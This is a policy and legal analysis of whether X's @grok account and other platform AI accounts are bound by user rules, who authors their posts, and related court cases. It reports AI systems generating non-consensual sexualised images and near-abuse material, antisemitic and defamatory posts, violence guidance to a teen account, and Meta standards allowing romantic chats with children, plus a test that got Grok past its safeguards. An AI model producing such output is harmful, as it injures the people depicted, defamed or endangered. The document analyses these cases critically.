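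Those figures come from unnamed government sources, not from X, and they don't show how many of the 600 account holders had prompted @grok and how many had only spread the images. The number of images is also small compared with @grok's output. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, found @grok posting about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over one day that month. At that rate, 3,500 images is about half an hour's output, although Oh's count was not limited to India or to illegal images.

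Oh made her count after the safety team's warning of 3 January, so the threat of punishment had not stopped the requests. It may have deterred some people, but there is no comparable count from before the warning to measure this. Many others may have assumed that a warning about illegal content didn't cover bikini pictures of adults. DiResta and Szóka write that the users X suspended were notably those whose images were, or came close to, child sexual abuse material.

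xAI's enforcement figures are much larger. In its July complaint, the company says that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material, leading to at least 244 arrests. Maruf (2026), in *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, gives these totals. They show that some people who misuse Grok do face serious consequences. But the complaint concerns xAI accounts and xAI's terms, which do not cover Grok on X, so the totals may include few or none of the people who prompted @grok in public. xAI also wants the defendant to cover its losses if any of his alleged victims sue the company, according to Tech Brew, which would turn the user's responsibility into a kind of insurance for xAI.

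Punishing users also depends on the company's help, because it holds the records of who asked for what. Michigan Public (2026) reported that new plaintiffs in a class action allege the company did not adequately share information about one alleged perpetrator with the authorities. According to Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot* (2026), the complaint says that a man used Grok to make thousands of abuse images from one photograph of his stepdaughter. xAI allegedly sent a single report with only the original, innocent photograph attached, and did not respond when investigators asked for the generated images and the data that would have identified him. If the plaintiffs prove this, the company failed to help catch the kind of user it says is to blame.

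## The view that the account is bound by the same rules as every other account

Some people think X should decide whether a post by @grok can stay up exactly as it would for a human account, regardless of who is to blame for the post. They read rules addressed to "accounts" or "users" as covering the company's own account too, because a post harms its target equally whoever publishes it.

A man could edit a colleague's photograph so that she appears in underwear, and post it on X. If he asks @grok to do it instead, her friends see the same picture in the same place, and she has the same reason to want it gone. On this view, X can still punish the man, but his guilt doesn't settle what should happen to the post or to the account that published it.

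Another argument for this view is fair notice. X publishes its rules so that people can know in advance what they may post and what they can report. If @grok follows a different, unpublished standard, people targeted by its posts can't tell whether a report has any chance of success. Other users may also be misled into assuming that whatever the platform's own account posts is allowed. Someone suspended for copying a joke from @grok would have a fair complaint.

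X has sometimes acted as if the ordinary rules applied. It removed some of the account's posts, and its safety teams investigated others. In August 2025, X briefly suspended the account without saying which rule it was enforcing.

### What X's rules say

X keeps its rules on one page, with a sentence or two on each subject and links to longer policies. The rule on hateful conduct begins, "You may not attack other people on the basis of race, ethnicity". The rule on intimate media forbids users to post intimate photos or videos of someone that were "produced or distributed without their consent". Nothing on the page exempts Grok or X's own accounts.

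The longer policies on intimate media and abuse contain no exemption either. They also help answer a question raised by the January 2026 images, whether a bikini edit of an adult breaks the rules. X's *Abuse and Harassment* (2024) prohibits unwanted sexual content, including anything that "otherwise sexualizes an individual without their consent". That wording dates from March 2024, so most of the bikini edits seem to have broken a rule that was almost two years old.

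X has since made its rules more explicit. Its *Non-consensual nudity policy* (2026), dated August, covers AI-generated images that sexualise a specific person, and lists prompting, generating and sharing as separate violations. When someone uses @grok to undress a stranger, the user prompts and the @grok account generates and shares the image. X adds that it may suspend any account it identifies as the "original poster" of such an image, which is @grok when @grok makes the image and publishes it in a reply.

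This policy was probably written with Grok in mind, although it doesn't name Grok. One of its examples of consent is a reply from the person pictured that reads, "Love this! Make another one", which is something people say to an image generator. The example is also a little odd as a test of consent, because the person can only send that reply after the image is public.

X's *Automation rules* (2026) state that "automated activity is subject to the X Rules" and require anyone who runs an AI reply bot to get X's written approval first. A bot may reply only to people who have asked to hear from it, and it must let them opt out. A user who tags @grok has clearly asked for a reply, but in July 2025 @grok wrongly tagged an account whose owner had not asked to hear from it.

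X did write one exemption for Grok, in its developer guidelines. These forbid developers to use X's data to train AI models, with the words "Grok excepted". X can evidently exempt Grok when it wants to, so a lawyer might infer that rules without those words apply to Grok. I wouldn't put much weight on this, since the exemption is about data and X may never have considered whether Grok's account needed one for posts.

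X's general rules cover @grok on any natural reading, but its bot rules may not apply. X's *About automated account labels* describes automated accounts as ones that act through X's programming interface and that "other people on X" create and manage, whereas @grok belongs to X's own corporate group. Elsewhere X calls Grok "an enhancement of X's functions", which makes it sound more like a search box than an account holder, but @grok publishes posts under its own name, as account holders do.

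The word "bound" raises a legal difficulty. The terms of service reproduced in X's *California Terms of Service Report* (2025) are a contract between "you" and X Corp. that includes the rules. A company can't make a contract with itself, so if X Corp. holds the @grok account, nobody could sue it for breaking its agreement with X Corp. The rules would then work more like a public promise about what X will allow on its platform.

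### Whether the company's account should meet a higher standard

Some people would go further and hold a company's own account to a stricter standard than the company holds its users to. X tolerates much unpleasantness from people because it values their freedom to speak, and it introduces its abuse policy by calling free expression "a human right". This reason doesn't carry over easily to @grok. Its readers have an interest in frank answers, but an answer can usually be frank without insulting anyone.

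Scale is another reason. A person who misjudges a joke posts one bad joke, but a bad setting in @grok can affect every reply until someone changes it.

X already holds other people's bots to a stricter standard than human users. It doesn't act against every insult one person posts about another, but under its automation rules, a bot may not reply to people with profanity or other sensitive content unless they have clearly shown they want it. X also recommends that bots filter their responses for sensitive language in the posts and usernames they respond to. X could therefore hold @grok to a higher standard without writing many new rules, starting with the ones it wrote for outside bots such as AskPerplexity.

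The drawback is that a very cautious @grok would be less useful to someone who wants to know what a slur means, or who wants a blunt answer about a politician. The "rebellious streak" that X's help page attributes to Grok is also part of what the company is selling. This is a decent argument for leaving the account some freedom in political debate, but a poor one for letting it sexualise or accuse private people, which few users need from an assistant.

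### Six documents for one post

The X Rules are one of several documents that can apply to a post by an AI account. Different people write these documents for different readers.

| Document | Who writes it | Whom it addresses | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community rules | Volunteer moderators, as on Reddit | Members of one community | Yes |
| Platform rules | The platform | Everyone who posts there | Yes |
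| Terms of service | The platform, and separately the operator | Users, as a contract | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy | The operator | People who use the model | Yes |
| Internal output standards | The operator's policy, legal and engineering staff | Staff and contractors who train and test the model | Usually not |
| System prompt | The operator's staff | The model | Partly, for @grok |

The first four documents mostly set rules for people's behavior. Only the last two are mainly meant to control the model's output, and they are the hardest for outsiders to check.

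These documents can conflict. Suppose a woman posts a beach photograph of herself and asks @grok to put her in a smaller bikini. X's August 2026 policy allows this because she is the person pictured and she asked for it. The acceptable use policy of SpaceXSI, Grok's operator, forbids users to alter a real person's image to show them in a sexual context, with no exception for consent. The ban appears in a list of ways to violate someone's privacy, so a lenient reader might not apply it to her. Formally, X's policy should prevail, because under SpaceXSI's terms, X's own terms govern Grok on X.

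In practice, @grok would probably refuse her request. The restriction that X announced on 14 January stopped @grok from editing any real person into revealing clothing, and if it is still in place, her consent makes no difference. Two weeks earlier, strangers had asked for bikini edits of women who had not agreed, and @grok published the images even though X's abuse policy prohibited them. Both times, what appeared depended on how the company had set up the tool. The written rules could matter only afterwards, if someone used them to take a post down.

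xAI and X can write matching rules when they want to. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) covers images inside Grok's own service, and X's *US Take It Down Act* page covers posts on X. Both define the banned images in almost identical words and include AI-made ones. Which company handles a report depends on where the image is.

### Meta's separate rulebook

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved. Staff and contractors used it to decide which chatbot answers to treat as acceptable when they built and trained Meta's AI products.

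These standards allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed it to demean people on the basis of protected characteristics, and listed a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people as an acceptable answer. The chatbot could make false statements about real people if it added that the statements were untrue.

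Meta's rules for users were stricter. Its *Hateful Conduct* policy bans direct attacks on people, as opposed to concepts or institutions, on the basis of characteristics such as race. A user who posted that paragraph on Facebook would very probably have broken it. So Meta was prepared to let its model write something it would have removed from a user's page.

One possible defence is that most chatbot answers are private. A racist paragraph that one adult requests and nobody else sees does less harm than a public post, and a novelist might have a reason to ask for one. Privacy can justify some difference between the two sets of rules, but not the passages about children, because the child whom the rules should protect is the one talking to the chatbot.

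Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the passages on children were mistaken and inconsistent with company policy, and Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them. Stone also said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had raised, and the company declined to provide the updated document. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell which standards apply to @meta.ai, Meta's public account on Threads.

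Later in August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's platforms hosted flirtatious chatbots that used the names and likenesses of Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson and other celebrities without permission. Users had made many of them with Meta's tools, but a Meta employee had made at least three. Some bots insisted they were the real celebrities, and some produced pictures of the celebrities in lingerie or in the bath. Stone said Meta's rules already prohibited intimate images of public figures and direct impersonation, and blamed poor enforcement. Meta deleted about a dozen of the bots shortly before the story appeared. Giving the bots the same rules as users would not have been enough without better enforcement.

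Rules for users can also fit AI images badly, even when they mention such images. Meta's *Adult Sexual Exploitation* policy includes AI-generated pictures in its ban on non-consensual intimate imagery, but one of its conditions is that the imagery was "produced in a private setting". That condition is hard to interpret for a picture generated by a model.

In January 2025, users noticed profiles that Meta had created for its AI characters in 2023 and found that they couldn't block them. Meta deleted the profiles and said that a bug had prevented blocking. Threads users can't block @meta.ai either, though they could if the account had to follow the same rules as every other account.

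### Reddit Answers and community rules

On Reddit, volunteer moderators run each community and add their own rules to the platform's. Reddit Answers, an AI feature that summarises what users have posted, bypassed them. It isn't an account, but it raises the same question about whose rules apply.

404 Media, a technology news site, reported in October 2025 that Reddit Answers had suggested kratom, a plant-based drug with opioid-like effects, under a post about pain relief in a community for family doctors. In answer to another question, it cited a user's favourable account of taking heroin. Moderators could have removed such a comment from a human member and banned its author, but they had no way to switch off Reddit Answers in their communities. After complaints, Reddit stopped showing the feature's answers under posts on sensitive topics.

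The advice came from what real people had written elsewhere on Reddit. A story about heroin may be acceptable in a forum where drug users talk about their lives but dangerous as an answer to a medical question. This is a good reason to apply the rules of the community where the answer appears and to let its moderators enforce them.

### Looser limits in public than in private

Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* (2026) found that @grok followed looser rules than Grok's private app, which gives supporters of a higher standard a reason to complain. From November 2025 to 22 January 2026, its testers compared the iOS app, the Grok website and the @grok account, using test accounts for ages 13 to 17 and free and paid plans. They avoided sophisticated tricks that most teenagers wouldn't know.

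The testers found that @grok tolerated stereotypes, abuse, hate speech and conspiracy theories more than the app did. @grok also mimicked accents more often and was less definite that well-known hoaxes were false. When a tester with an account set to age 14 asked @grok about violence, it gave specific guidance.

Common Sense Media describes this as "weaker content rules", but its testers saw only the answers. The difference could come from a looser system prompt, from the shorter replies on X, which leave less room for caveats, or from the hostile threads that the model reads before it answers. The assessment's side-by-side examples also can't show how large the gap is. Even so, a gap in this direction is hard to defend, because @grok's bad answers are public, while a bad answer in the app reaches only the person who asked for it.

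### Rules that assume a human author

A common objection is that many rules depend on what the author intended, and a model may not have intentions. X defines targeted harassment as "malicious, unreciprocated targeting". Under X's *Private Content* (2024) policy, reviewers consider why someone shared another person's details, so they can treat attempts to help in a crisis differently from attempts to harass. *Twitter removes transgender protection policy in last update to its content guidelines* (Weatherbed and Roth, 2023) quoted a version of the hateful conduct policy that covered content that "intends to dehumanize". If X's reviewers ask @grok what it intended, they can't rely on its answer.

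But many rules don't require intent. A sexualised image of a child breaks X's rules whatever the poster intended, and so does an intimate image of an adult who didn't consent. These rules cover much of the worst material @grok has posted.

X also enforces its abuse rules without knowing much about anyone's intentions. According to its California filing, X detects abuse with a model trained on past violations, and its systems sometimes act on a flagged post without human review. Such a system can only infer malice from the post and its context, and it could do the same for a post by @grok.

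Intent often excuses a post, too, as when someone quotes a slur to condemn it or friends insult each other for fun. If X ignored intent when it judged @grok, it would remove some harmless posts. That would be a serious loss for a person but a small one for a bot, because the bot can answer again in different words.

Rules on authenticity need more adjustment, because asking whether @grok is pretending to be someone else makes little sense when it posts under its own name. Readers mostly need to know that the account is automated, who operates it and how to reach a human. X already requires outside developers to provide this information through a label, the operator's name in the profile and a link to an account that a person manages.

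The ordinary rules are weakest on false statements, such as @grok's accusation against the woman it misidentified in July 2025. Under X's privacy policy, names, rumours and accusations don't count as private information, and the harassment rule requires malice. Holocaust denial breaks X's abuse policy only when someone shares it in an "abusive context", so a calm denial in answer to a polite question about history might not break it. X has good reason to be lenient about users' falsehoods, because it can't settle every factual dispute between them. That reason is much weaker for an account that X's own corporate group runs, and applying exactly the same rules to @grok would allow some of its most harmful mistakes.

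## The view that the posts are the company's own speech

Some people think the company behind @grok is the author or publisher of whatever the account posts, because it trains the model, writes the system prompt and controls the account. On this view, the company can't excuse a false accusation by saying that a user asked for the post, just as a newspaper can't excuse one by saying that a reader asked for the article. Nor can it claim the legal protections meant for companies that only store or pass on what other people write.

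The account's history supports this view. In July 2025, xAI used @grok to announce that it was removing the antisemitic posts. Readers saw the company's statement and the model's output under the same name, so they had little reason to attribute them to different speakers.

Being the author of a post doesn't by itself make a company liable. A court would still have to find, for example, that the post was false and damaging or that it invaded someone's privacy. Treating the posts as the company's own speech only removes the defence that the words were somebody else's, and the value of that defence varies a great deal between countries.

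### The UK: a user's tool or the provider's bot

The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* gives platforms duties about illegal and harmful posts, and most of these duties concern "user-generated content". Section 55 defines this as content that a user generates on the service, uploads or shares, and that other users may encounter. Content still counts as the user's if it comes from "software or an automated tool applied by the user". The section also treats a bot as a user if its functions include interacting with user-generated content and it is "not controlled by or on behalf of the provider".

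Suppose a man replies to a colleague's photograph with "@grok put her in a bikini", and @grok publishes the edited picture. The picture is probably user-generated content under the tool provision, because he chose the photograph and the edit and used @grok to make it. The word "apply" seems broad enough to cover a typed instruction, although a lawyer could object that he only sent a request to an account that might have refused. Nothing in section 55 requires the user to control the tool or to publish the result personally.

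Under the bot provision, @grok is not a user if X controls it, even though it interacts with users' posts. This doesn't change the result under the tool provision, because the bot provision determines whether the account can be a user in its own right, and the man is already a user.

On the same reading, an accusation that @grok makes up in answer to a neutral question would also count as user-generated, because the person who asked applied the tool. Section 55 helps to decide what a platform must assess and moderate. The result would be absurd as a finding about who wrote the accusation, but a target who wants to sue for defamation would rely on other law. If the account posts without any request, as @meta.ai does on Threads, no user has applied the tool, so the post is not user-generated.

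Section 55 calls content of that kind "provider content", which covers anything the provider, or someone acting for it, publishes on the service, including through an automated tool the provider makes available there. This describes @grok very well. But Parliament excluded user-generated content from the definition, so the bikini picture counts as user-generated content as long as the tool provision covers it.

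The Act defines provider content for a narrow purpose, which is to exempt comments on it from the main duties, presumably so that a news site doesn't take on all of those duties just because readers can comment under its articles. If @grok's picture were provider content, the comments below it would also be exempt. X would have duties about a threat posted under the man's own upload, but not about the same threat posted under @grok's picture. That is a good reason for Ofcom to read the tool provision generously.

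Whether @grok is a user of X depends on who controls the bot and for whom. The fact that X and xAI are separate companies with shared ownership doesn't settle this. Section 226 of the Act defines the provider as the entity that controls who can use the platform, "and that entity alone". For X in the UK, this is an Irish company, X Internet Unlimited Company. If xAI runs @grok for its own purposes, the provider doesn't control the bot, and @grok is a user of X just as Perplexity's bot is. @grok is not a user if xAI runs it on X's behalf, which X's description of Grok as "an enhancement of X's functions" suggests.

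X has little to gain from insisting on the separation. The man's picture is user-generated either way, and if @grok is a user, X must moderate even its unprompted posts.

*Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, also concludes that AI-generated material counts as user-generated when users share it. It quotes Ofcom, which is investigating X, as saying that a chatbot falls under the Act if it "enables users to share" its output with other users. Both statements are about sharing by users, so neither quite fits an image shared by the company's own account.

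None of this gives X immunity. Under the OSA, classifying content as "user-generated" creates duties for the platform. The UK's hosting exemption is in older regulations that came from EU law.

### The EU: information "provided by" a recipient

Under Article 3 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a hosting service stores "information provided by, and at the request of, a recipient of the service". A recipient is any person or company that uses the service, for instance to find information or publish it. Under the hosting exemption in Article 6, the platform isn't liable for what it stores for a recipient if it doesn't know the material is illegal and acts quickly once it finds out.

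The bikini picture meets only half of that definition. @grok posted it at the man's request, but the model generated it and he provided only a short instruction. Under the DSA's preamble, the exemption should not cover information that comes from the provider itself. On this reading, the authorship view is right about EU law, and X can't use the exemption for what @grok generates.

X could answer that the recipient is xAI, a separate company that uses X to publish. Article 6 withdraws the exemption when a recipient acts under the platform's authority or control, but here xAI seems to control X, which it bought in 2025. Read literally, Article 6 might let X keep the exemption for posts by its own parent group. A court would probably resist this reading, because the exemption exists on the grounds that a host can't be expected to know what strangers upload, and xAI is not a stranger to X.

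If @grok's posts are X's own, X loses its exemption for them, but part of the DSA may also stop applying to them. Article 3 defines content moderation as action against illegal or rule-breaking information "provided by recipients of the service", so deleting the posts may no longer count as moderation. Platforms must publish reports on their content moderation and send a statement of reasons to the user whose content they restrict. If the deletions aren't moderation, X could leave them out of its reports.

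If @grok posts count as X's own speech, the main loss could be the public record of how many X removed and why. Outsiders already lacked that information after the antisemitic posts of July 2025. Article 16 of the Digital Services Act would still let anyone report illegal information on a hosting service, whoever provided it. The duty to assess systemic risks would still cover the design of the service, including Grok, and the European Commission is investigating X under that duty.

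### The Hamburg order on a false statement

A German court has come close to adopting the authorship view. On 6 August 2025, @grok replied to a user in German with a list of institutions it described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association that @grok said got a high share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any public money, directly or indirectly, and asked the regional court in Hamburg for an injunction.

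The court granted the injunction on 23 September without an oral hearing, partly because the post was still online (LG Hamburg, 2025). Because the post's claim was damaging in its context, xAI had to provide some evidence that it was true. The company had a chance to respond but offered none, so the court treated the claim as false.

The judges also rejected the idea that readers discount a statement because an AI generated it. They reasoned that readers would give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok describes them as based on facts.

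The judges explained their reasoning on authorship in two sentences. They held that xAI must answer for the AI's statements because it operates the account, and that it had in any case made the statements its own by presenting them there. Making a statement one's own is an established idea in German law, and courts also apply it to people who repeat someone else's words as if they were theirs. The judges could therefore hold xAI responsible without deciding who the author was in any stricter sense. They didn't discuss the user's prompt or the DSA's hosting exemption.

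The court prohibited xAI from making or spreading the claim about Campact, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. xAI also had to pay the costs of the case, which the court valued at €10,000. The court awarded no damages. heise online's *LG Hamburg* describes xAI's task as making sure that its AI no longer makes the claim, which is harder than deleting one post.

The order is a fairly weak precedent, because it is a preliminary decision and xAI didn't defend the truth of the statement. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* also notes that the court based its jurisdiction on the post's German readership, not just on the fact that people in Germany can use X. The case is still useful because the mistake, one wrong line in a list, is the kind that @grok could make on any day.

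In May 2026 another German court, LG München I (2026), similarly barred a search company from spreading false claims that a firm ran scams and lured customers into subscriptions. The claims had appeared in an AI-generated overview of search results.

### The Amsterdam order on undressing images

The Amsterdam case involved images, and the judge left the question of authorship open. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that works against online sexual abuse, sued xAI, X Corp. and X's Irish company. The companies agreed that Grok shouldn't be able to undress people without their consent, but said their January 2026 safeguards already prevented this. But on 9 March, Offlimits got Grok to generate a video of a real man undressing. Its lawyers sent the companies examples two days later.

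The companies argued that the user makes such an image and "uses Grok as a tool". In the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim judgment of 26 March 2026* (2026), the judge ruled that this did not prevent an injunction. xAI controlled what Grok could do, so it was the right party to prevent unlawful images, "irrespective of whether the defendants are independently liable". The ban on undressing images rested on data protection law, since making one involves processing the personal data of the person shown. The ban on child abuse material rested on a general duty of care, because such images can show people who don't exist.

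Critics of xAI can't cite this decision as a ruling that the company wrote the posts, because the judge called xAI an "internet intermediary", a label the authorship view rejects. But the label did little to help the company. Similarly, in EU law, Article 6 of the DSA lets courts order a host to end or prevent an infringement even when the host isn't liable for it.

The judge prohibited xAI from generating or distributing images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent, and from producing or distributing child abuse images in the Netherlands. X's Irish company may not offer Grok on the platform while xAI breaches either ban. The same restriction applies to X Corp., the American company, but only while xAI breaches the ban on undressing images. Each company faces a penalty of €100,000 a day for breaches, up to €10 million.

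Offlimits (2026) argues that the order works worldwide, because Grok doesn't check where the people in its pictures live. The order protects only Dutch residents, but xAI would probably have to follow it worldwide to be sure of complying.

### The United States: information from "another" provider

Section 230 gives American platforms stronger protection than the European hosting exemption does, because it can apply even after a platform learns about a harmful post. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* sets out the test for immunity that a court in that state used. The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the information, and the information must come from "another" information content provider.

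xAI, which operates @grok, has the most trouble with the word "another" in the statute. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A user who asks for a bikini picture is surely responsible in part, but if xAI is too, it can't say that the picture came from somebody else.

A federal court in California applied this reasoning to a platform's own AI in March 2026. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors had lost money after seeing fraudulent adverts for Chinese penny stocks on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which takes an advertiser's message and generates further text and images to promote it. Meta invoked Section 230, but the judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground. He wrote that the tool wouldn't have produced the wording without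 the scammers, "but that language is still the creation of Meta".

On the same day, the same judge dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a case about similar adverts. The plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread adverts that the scammers had written themselves, and Section 230 protected Meta. If other courts follow this distinction, X would keep its protection when it recommends a user's abusive post but lose it when @grok generates one.

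*Bouck* has limits as a precedent. The March ruling took the plaintiffs' allegations as true, and in June the judge dismissed the case because federal securities law barred the claims. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, describes this as a familiar pattern in which plaintiffs overcome Section 230 but lose on other grounds. He thinks the March ruling could be read to mean that Section 230 doesn't cover new output from a model, but may still cover text that the model copies word for word from a user or another source.

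Reason, a libertarian magazine that generally defends Section 230, also regards the chatbot as the information content provider. It adds that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that the law doesn't protect chatbots' output.

One of the two main answers from lawyers for AI companies is that a model only "remixes" information that other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* replies that this argument should fail whenever a plaintiff can prove that the false claim didn't exist before the chatbot produced it. @grok's accusation against the woman it misidentified in July 2025 might well be such a claim.

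Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* gives the other answer, that generative AI resembles the neutral algorithms that courts have long protected. It relies partly on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court found Twitter not liable for recommending content from the Islamic State. The comparison is much less convincing for a model that generates the picture, because Twitter's algorithm passed on videos that already existed.

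Some lawyers still expect courts to protect platforms, including Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, who told Fortune (2025) that courts would extend Section 230 "as far as possible." He said that Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a bill to exclude AI output from Section 230 because Hawley expected the same. Senator Ted Cruz's objection blocked the bill, so the courts still have to decide whether Section 230 covers AI output.

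X's corporate structure could matter more here than in the UK. If X Corp. and xAI are different companies, X Corp. could argue that @grok's posts come from xAI, "another" provider. The target could still sue xAI, so this argument wouldn't protect the whole group. *Bouck* is no guide on this point, since Meta ran both the platform and the tool.

### The suits against xAI

People pictured in Grok's images have brought several cases that could settle the point. A proposed class action filed in California on 23 January 2026 alleges that xAI failed to install safeguards and chose to profit from demand for humiliating images, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026).

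The facts fit the authorship view unusually well because the company's own account published the images. According to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026), one plaintiff, from South Carolina, posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had altered it and posted the result publicly. Another plaintiff says that Grok posted at least six altered images of her in two days.

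So far, the arguments have been largely about procedure. The judge refused xAI's request to pause the class action or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. In New York, another judge declined to delay the transfer to Texas of a woman's suit over nude images, Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reported in July.

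Three teenagers from Tennessee are also suing, alleging that Grok turned photographs of them into child abuse material. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors* (Miller, 2026) describes their case as a possible test of the limits of Section 230.

### The free-speech defence

If @grok's posts are xAI's own speech, the company loses one defence but may gain another, because it can claim First Amendment protection for the posts.

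A federal court in Florida considered this in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots told him. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. But she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court ruled on the question.

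The defence would be of limited use for Grok's worst posts. The First Amendment doesn't protect sexual abuse images of real children, and it doesn't fully protect defamation. In most defamation cases it does require some fault by the speaker, which is hard to apply to a model. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had invented an accusation of embezzlement against a radio host. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist who received the answer had seen warnings about errors and hadn't believed it. That reason is weaker for @grok, whose posts reach people who never chose to consult a chatbot.

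The defence is stronger against broad new laws. Minnesota passed a ban on "nudification" in May 2026 with only one lawmaker against, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The law forbids companies to let users create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts that the original photograph didn't show. xAI sued on free-speech grounds. On 4 September a judge refused to block the law because xAI hadn't shown it would suffer irreparable harm. He called the constitutional questions "complex" and left them for later, according to Gizmodo's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law*. On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*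 (2026).

xAI is not alone in its criticism. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota had supported an earlier version of the law but turned against the final one. It told reporters that creating the technology is protected speech, although it also recognised the harm to people in the images, according to Techdirt.

A company that calls itself a neutral tool in one court and a speaker in another is in an awkward position. Crowell & Moring, in a follow-up to their article, warn that a platform can lose protection both for its own speech and for other people's. The two arguments don't strictly contradict each other, because xAI can defend its users' right to make pictures without claiming to have made the pictures itself. But the more xAI presents Grok's output as its own expression, the harder it is to argue that the output came from "another" provider.

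### India's threat to withdraw protection

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act protects platforms from liability for "third party information" if they exercise due diligence. When the Indian government ordered X to deal with Grok's images in January 2026, it warned that X could lose this protection. Simmons & Simmons describe the order as a formal notice that X had failed in its due diligence.

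India's warning and the authorship view both threaten the same protection, but for different reasons. India assumed that X had the protection and might lose it through carelessness. On the authorship view, X never had it for Grok's posts, because they weren't a third party's information. India's approach is easier on a careful company, which keeps its protection even if Grok sometimes posts something illegal. It could be much harsher on a careless company, which might also become liable for what its human users post.

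### Whether the user is a co-author

One objection to the authorship view is that a user usually picks the subject of @grok's post, often the tone, and sometimes nearly every word. If someone writes, "@grok repeat after me: my landlord is a thief", and @grok does, it seems strange to call xAI the author of the accusation.

The example is fair, and Goldman's distinction between new and copied text accounts for it. The landlord's accuser wrote the sentence, and xAI is at most its publisher. Under the Hamburg court's approach, xAI might still be liable for the sentence, because it appeared on xAI's account as a statement by Grok. A newspaper can likewise be liable for readers' letters it prints.

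For most harmful posts, the objection shows only that there are two authors. If a man commissions a cruel cartoon of his neighbour and a magazine draws and prints it, the neighbour can complain about both the man and the magazine. American law already allows for this through the words "in whole or in part", and the *Bouck* judge counted Meta's contribution against it even though scammers had supplied the idea.

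The objection is better as an argument about how to divide the damages. A court could reasonably set the user's share based on how hard he worked to get around Grok's refusals.

### Whether liability would end public AI replies

Another objection is that no company could afford to be the author of so many unchecked posts. If one reply in 10,000 were defamatory, even the 60,000 or so conversations that Fontana and colleagues sampled each day would contain about six defamatory posts. A newspaper editor can read each article before it appears, but a service that answers within minutes can't have every reply checked this way. A company facing unlimited liability might stop @grok from discussing real people or switch off its public replies. Users would then lose a useful way to check a politician's claims.

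The objection is strong against strict liability, which is liability without fault. Minnesota's law comes close to this, with penalties of up to $500,000 for each use. xAI told the court that 100,000 banned images could cost it $50 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). Techdirt argues that the law could punish the company when people edit pictures of themselves. Penalties this large would push a cautious company to block many harmless edits.

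Even here, the evidence that the feature would disappear is weak. xAI had told the court that it would have "no practical choice" but to restrict image editing once the law took effect. Two days after the law took effect, Techdirt found no announcement of such a change, although xAI may have made changes quietly. There was also no sign that Minnesota had sought fines.

Ordinary law doesn't hold authors strictly liable for everything they write. American defamation law usually requires at least negligence. In Hamburg, xAI's authorship led to an injunction and the legal fees of a €10,000 case, which are hardly enough to end a service with millions of users.

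Lawmakers could also treat text and images differently. They could require the company to correct a factual mistake in a text reply quickly once someone complains, and to pay damages if it was careless or ignored the complaint. That would allow for honest errors in a fast public service. Sexualised images of real people deserve a stricter rule, because a correction doesn't undo the harm and @grok can answer questions without making them.

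## The view that the account is a product risk to be controlled before launch

Some people think that judging @grok's posts one at a time comes too late, whoever is to blame for them. They would treat the account as a product feature and require the company to find and fix its risks before release. On this view, the worst decision behind the sexualised images of January 2026 was the December 2025 launch of an editor that could alter strangers' photographs and publish the results.

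The volume of images supports this view. In May 2026 X promised the UK regulator Ofcom that it would review reports of illegal hate and terrorist posts within 24 hours on average. The promise does not concern Grok's images, according to *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says* (Figueiredo, 2026). But even if X had reviewed those images just as quickly, @grok would have posted about 160,000 more sexually suggestive or undressed images in those 24 hours, at the rate of 6,700 an hour that Genevieve Oh counted in January. Removed material may also return. According to Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X*, X reported that it had met its target, but Ofcom doubted how well X's tools worked because the same hate and terrorist material seemed to come back. A deleted Grok image can also come back if someone repeats the request.

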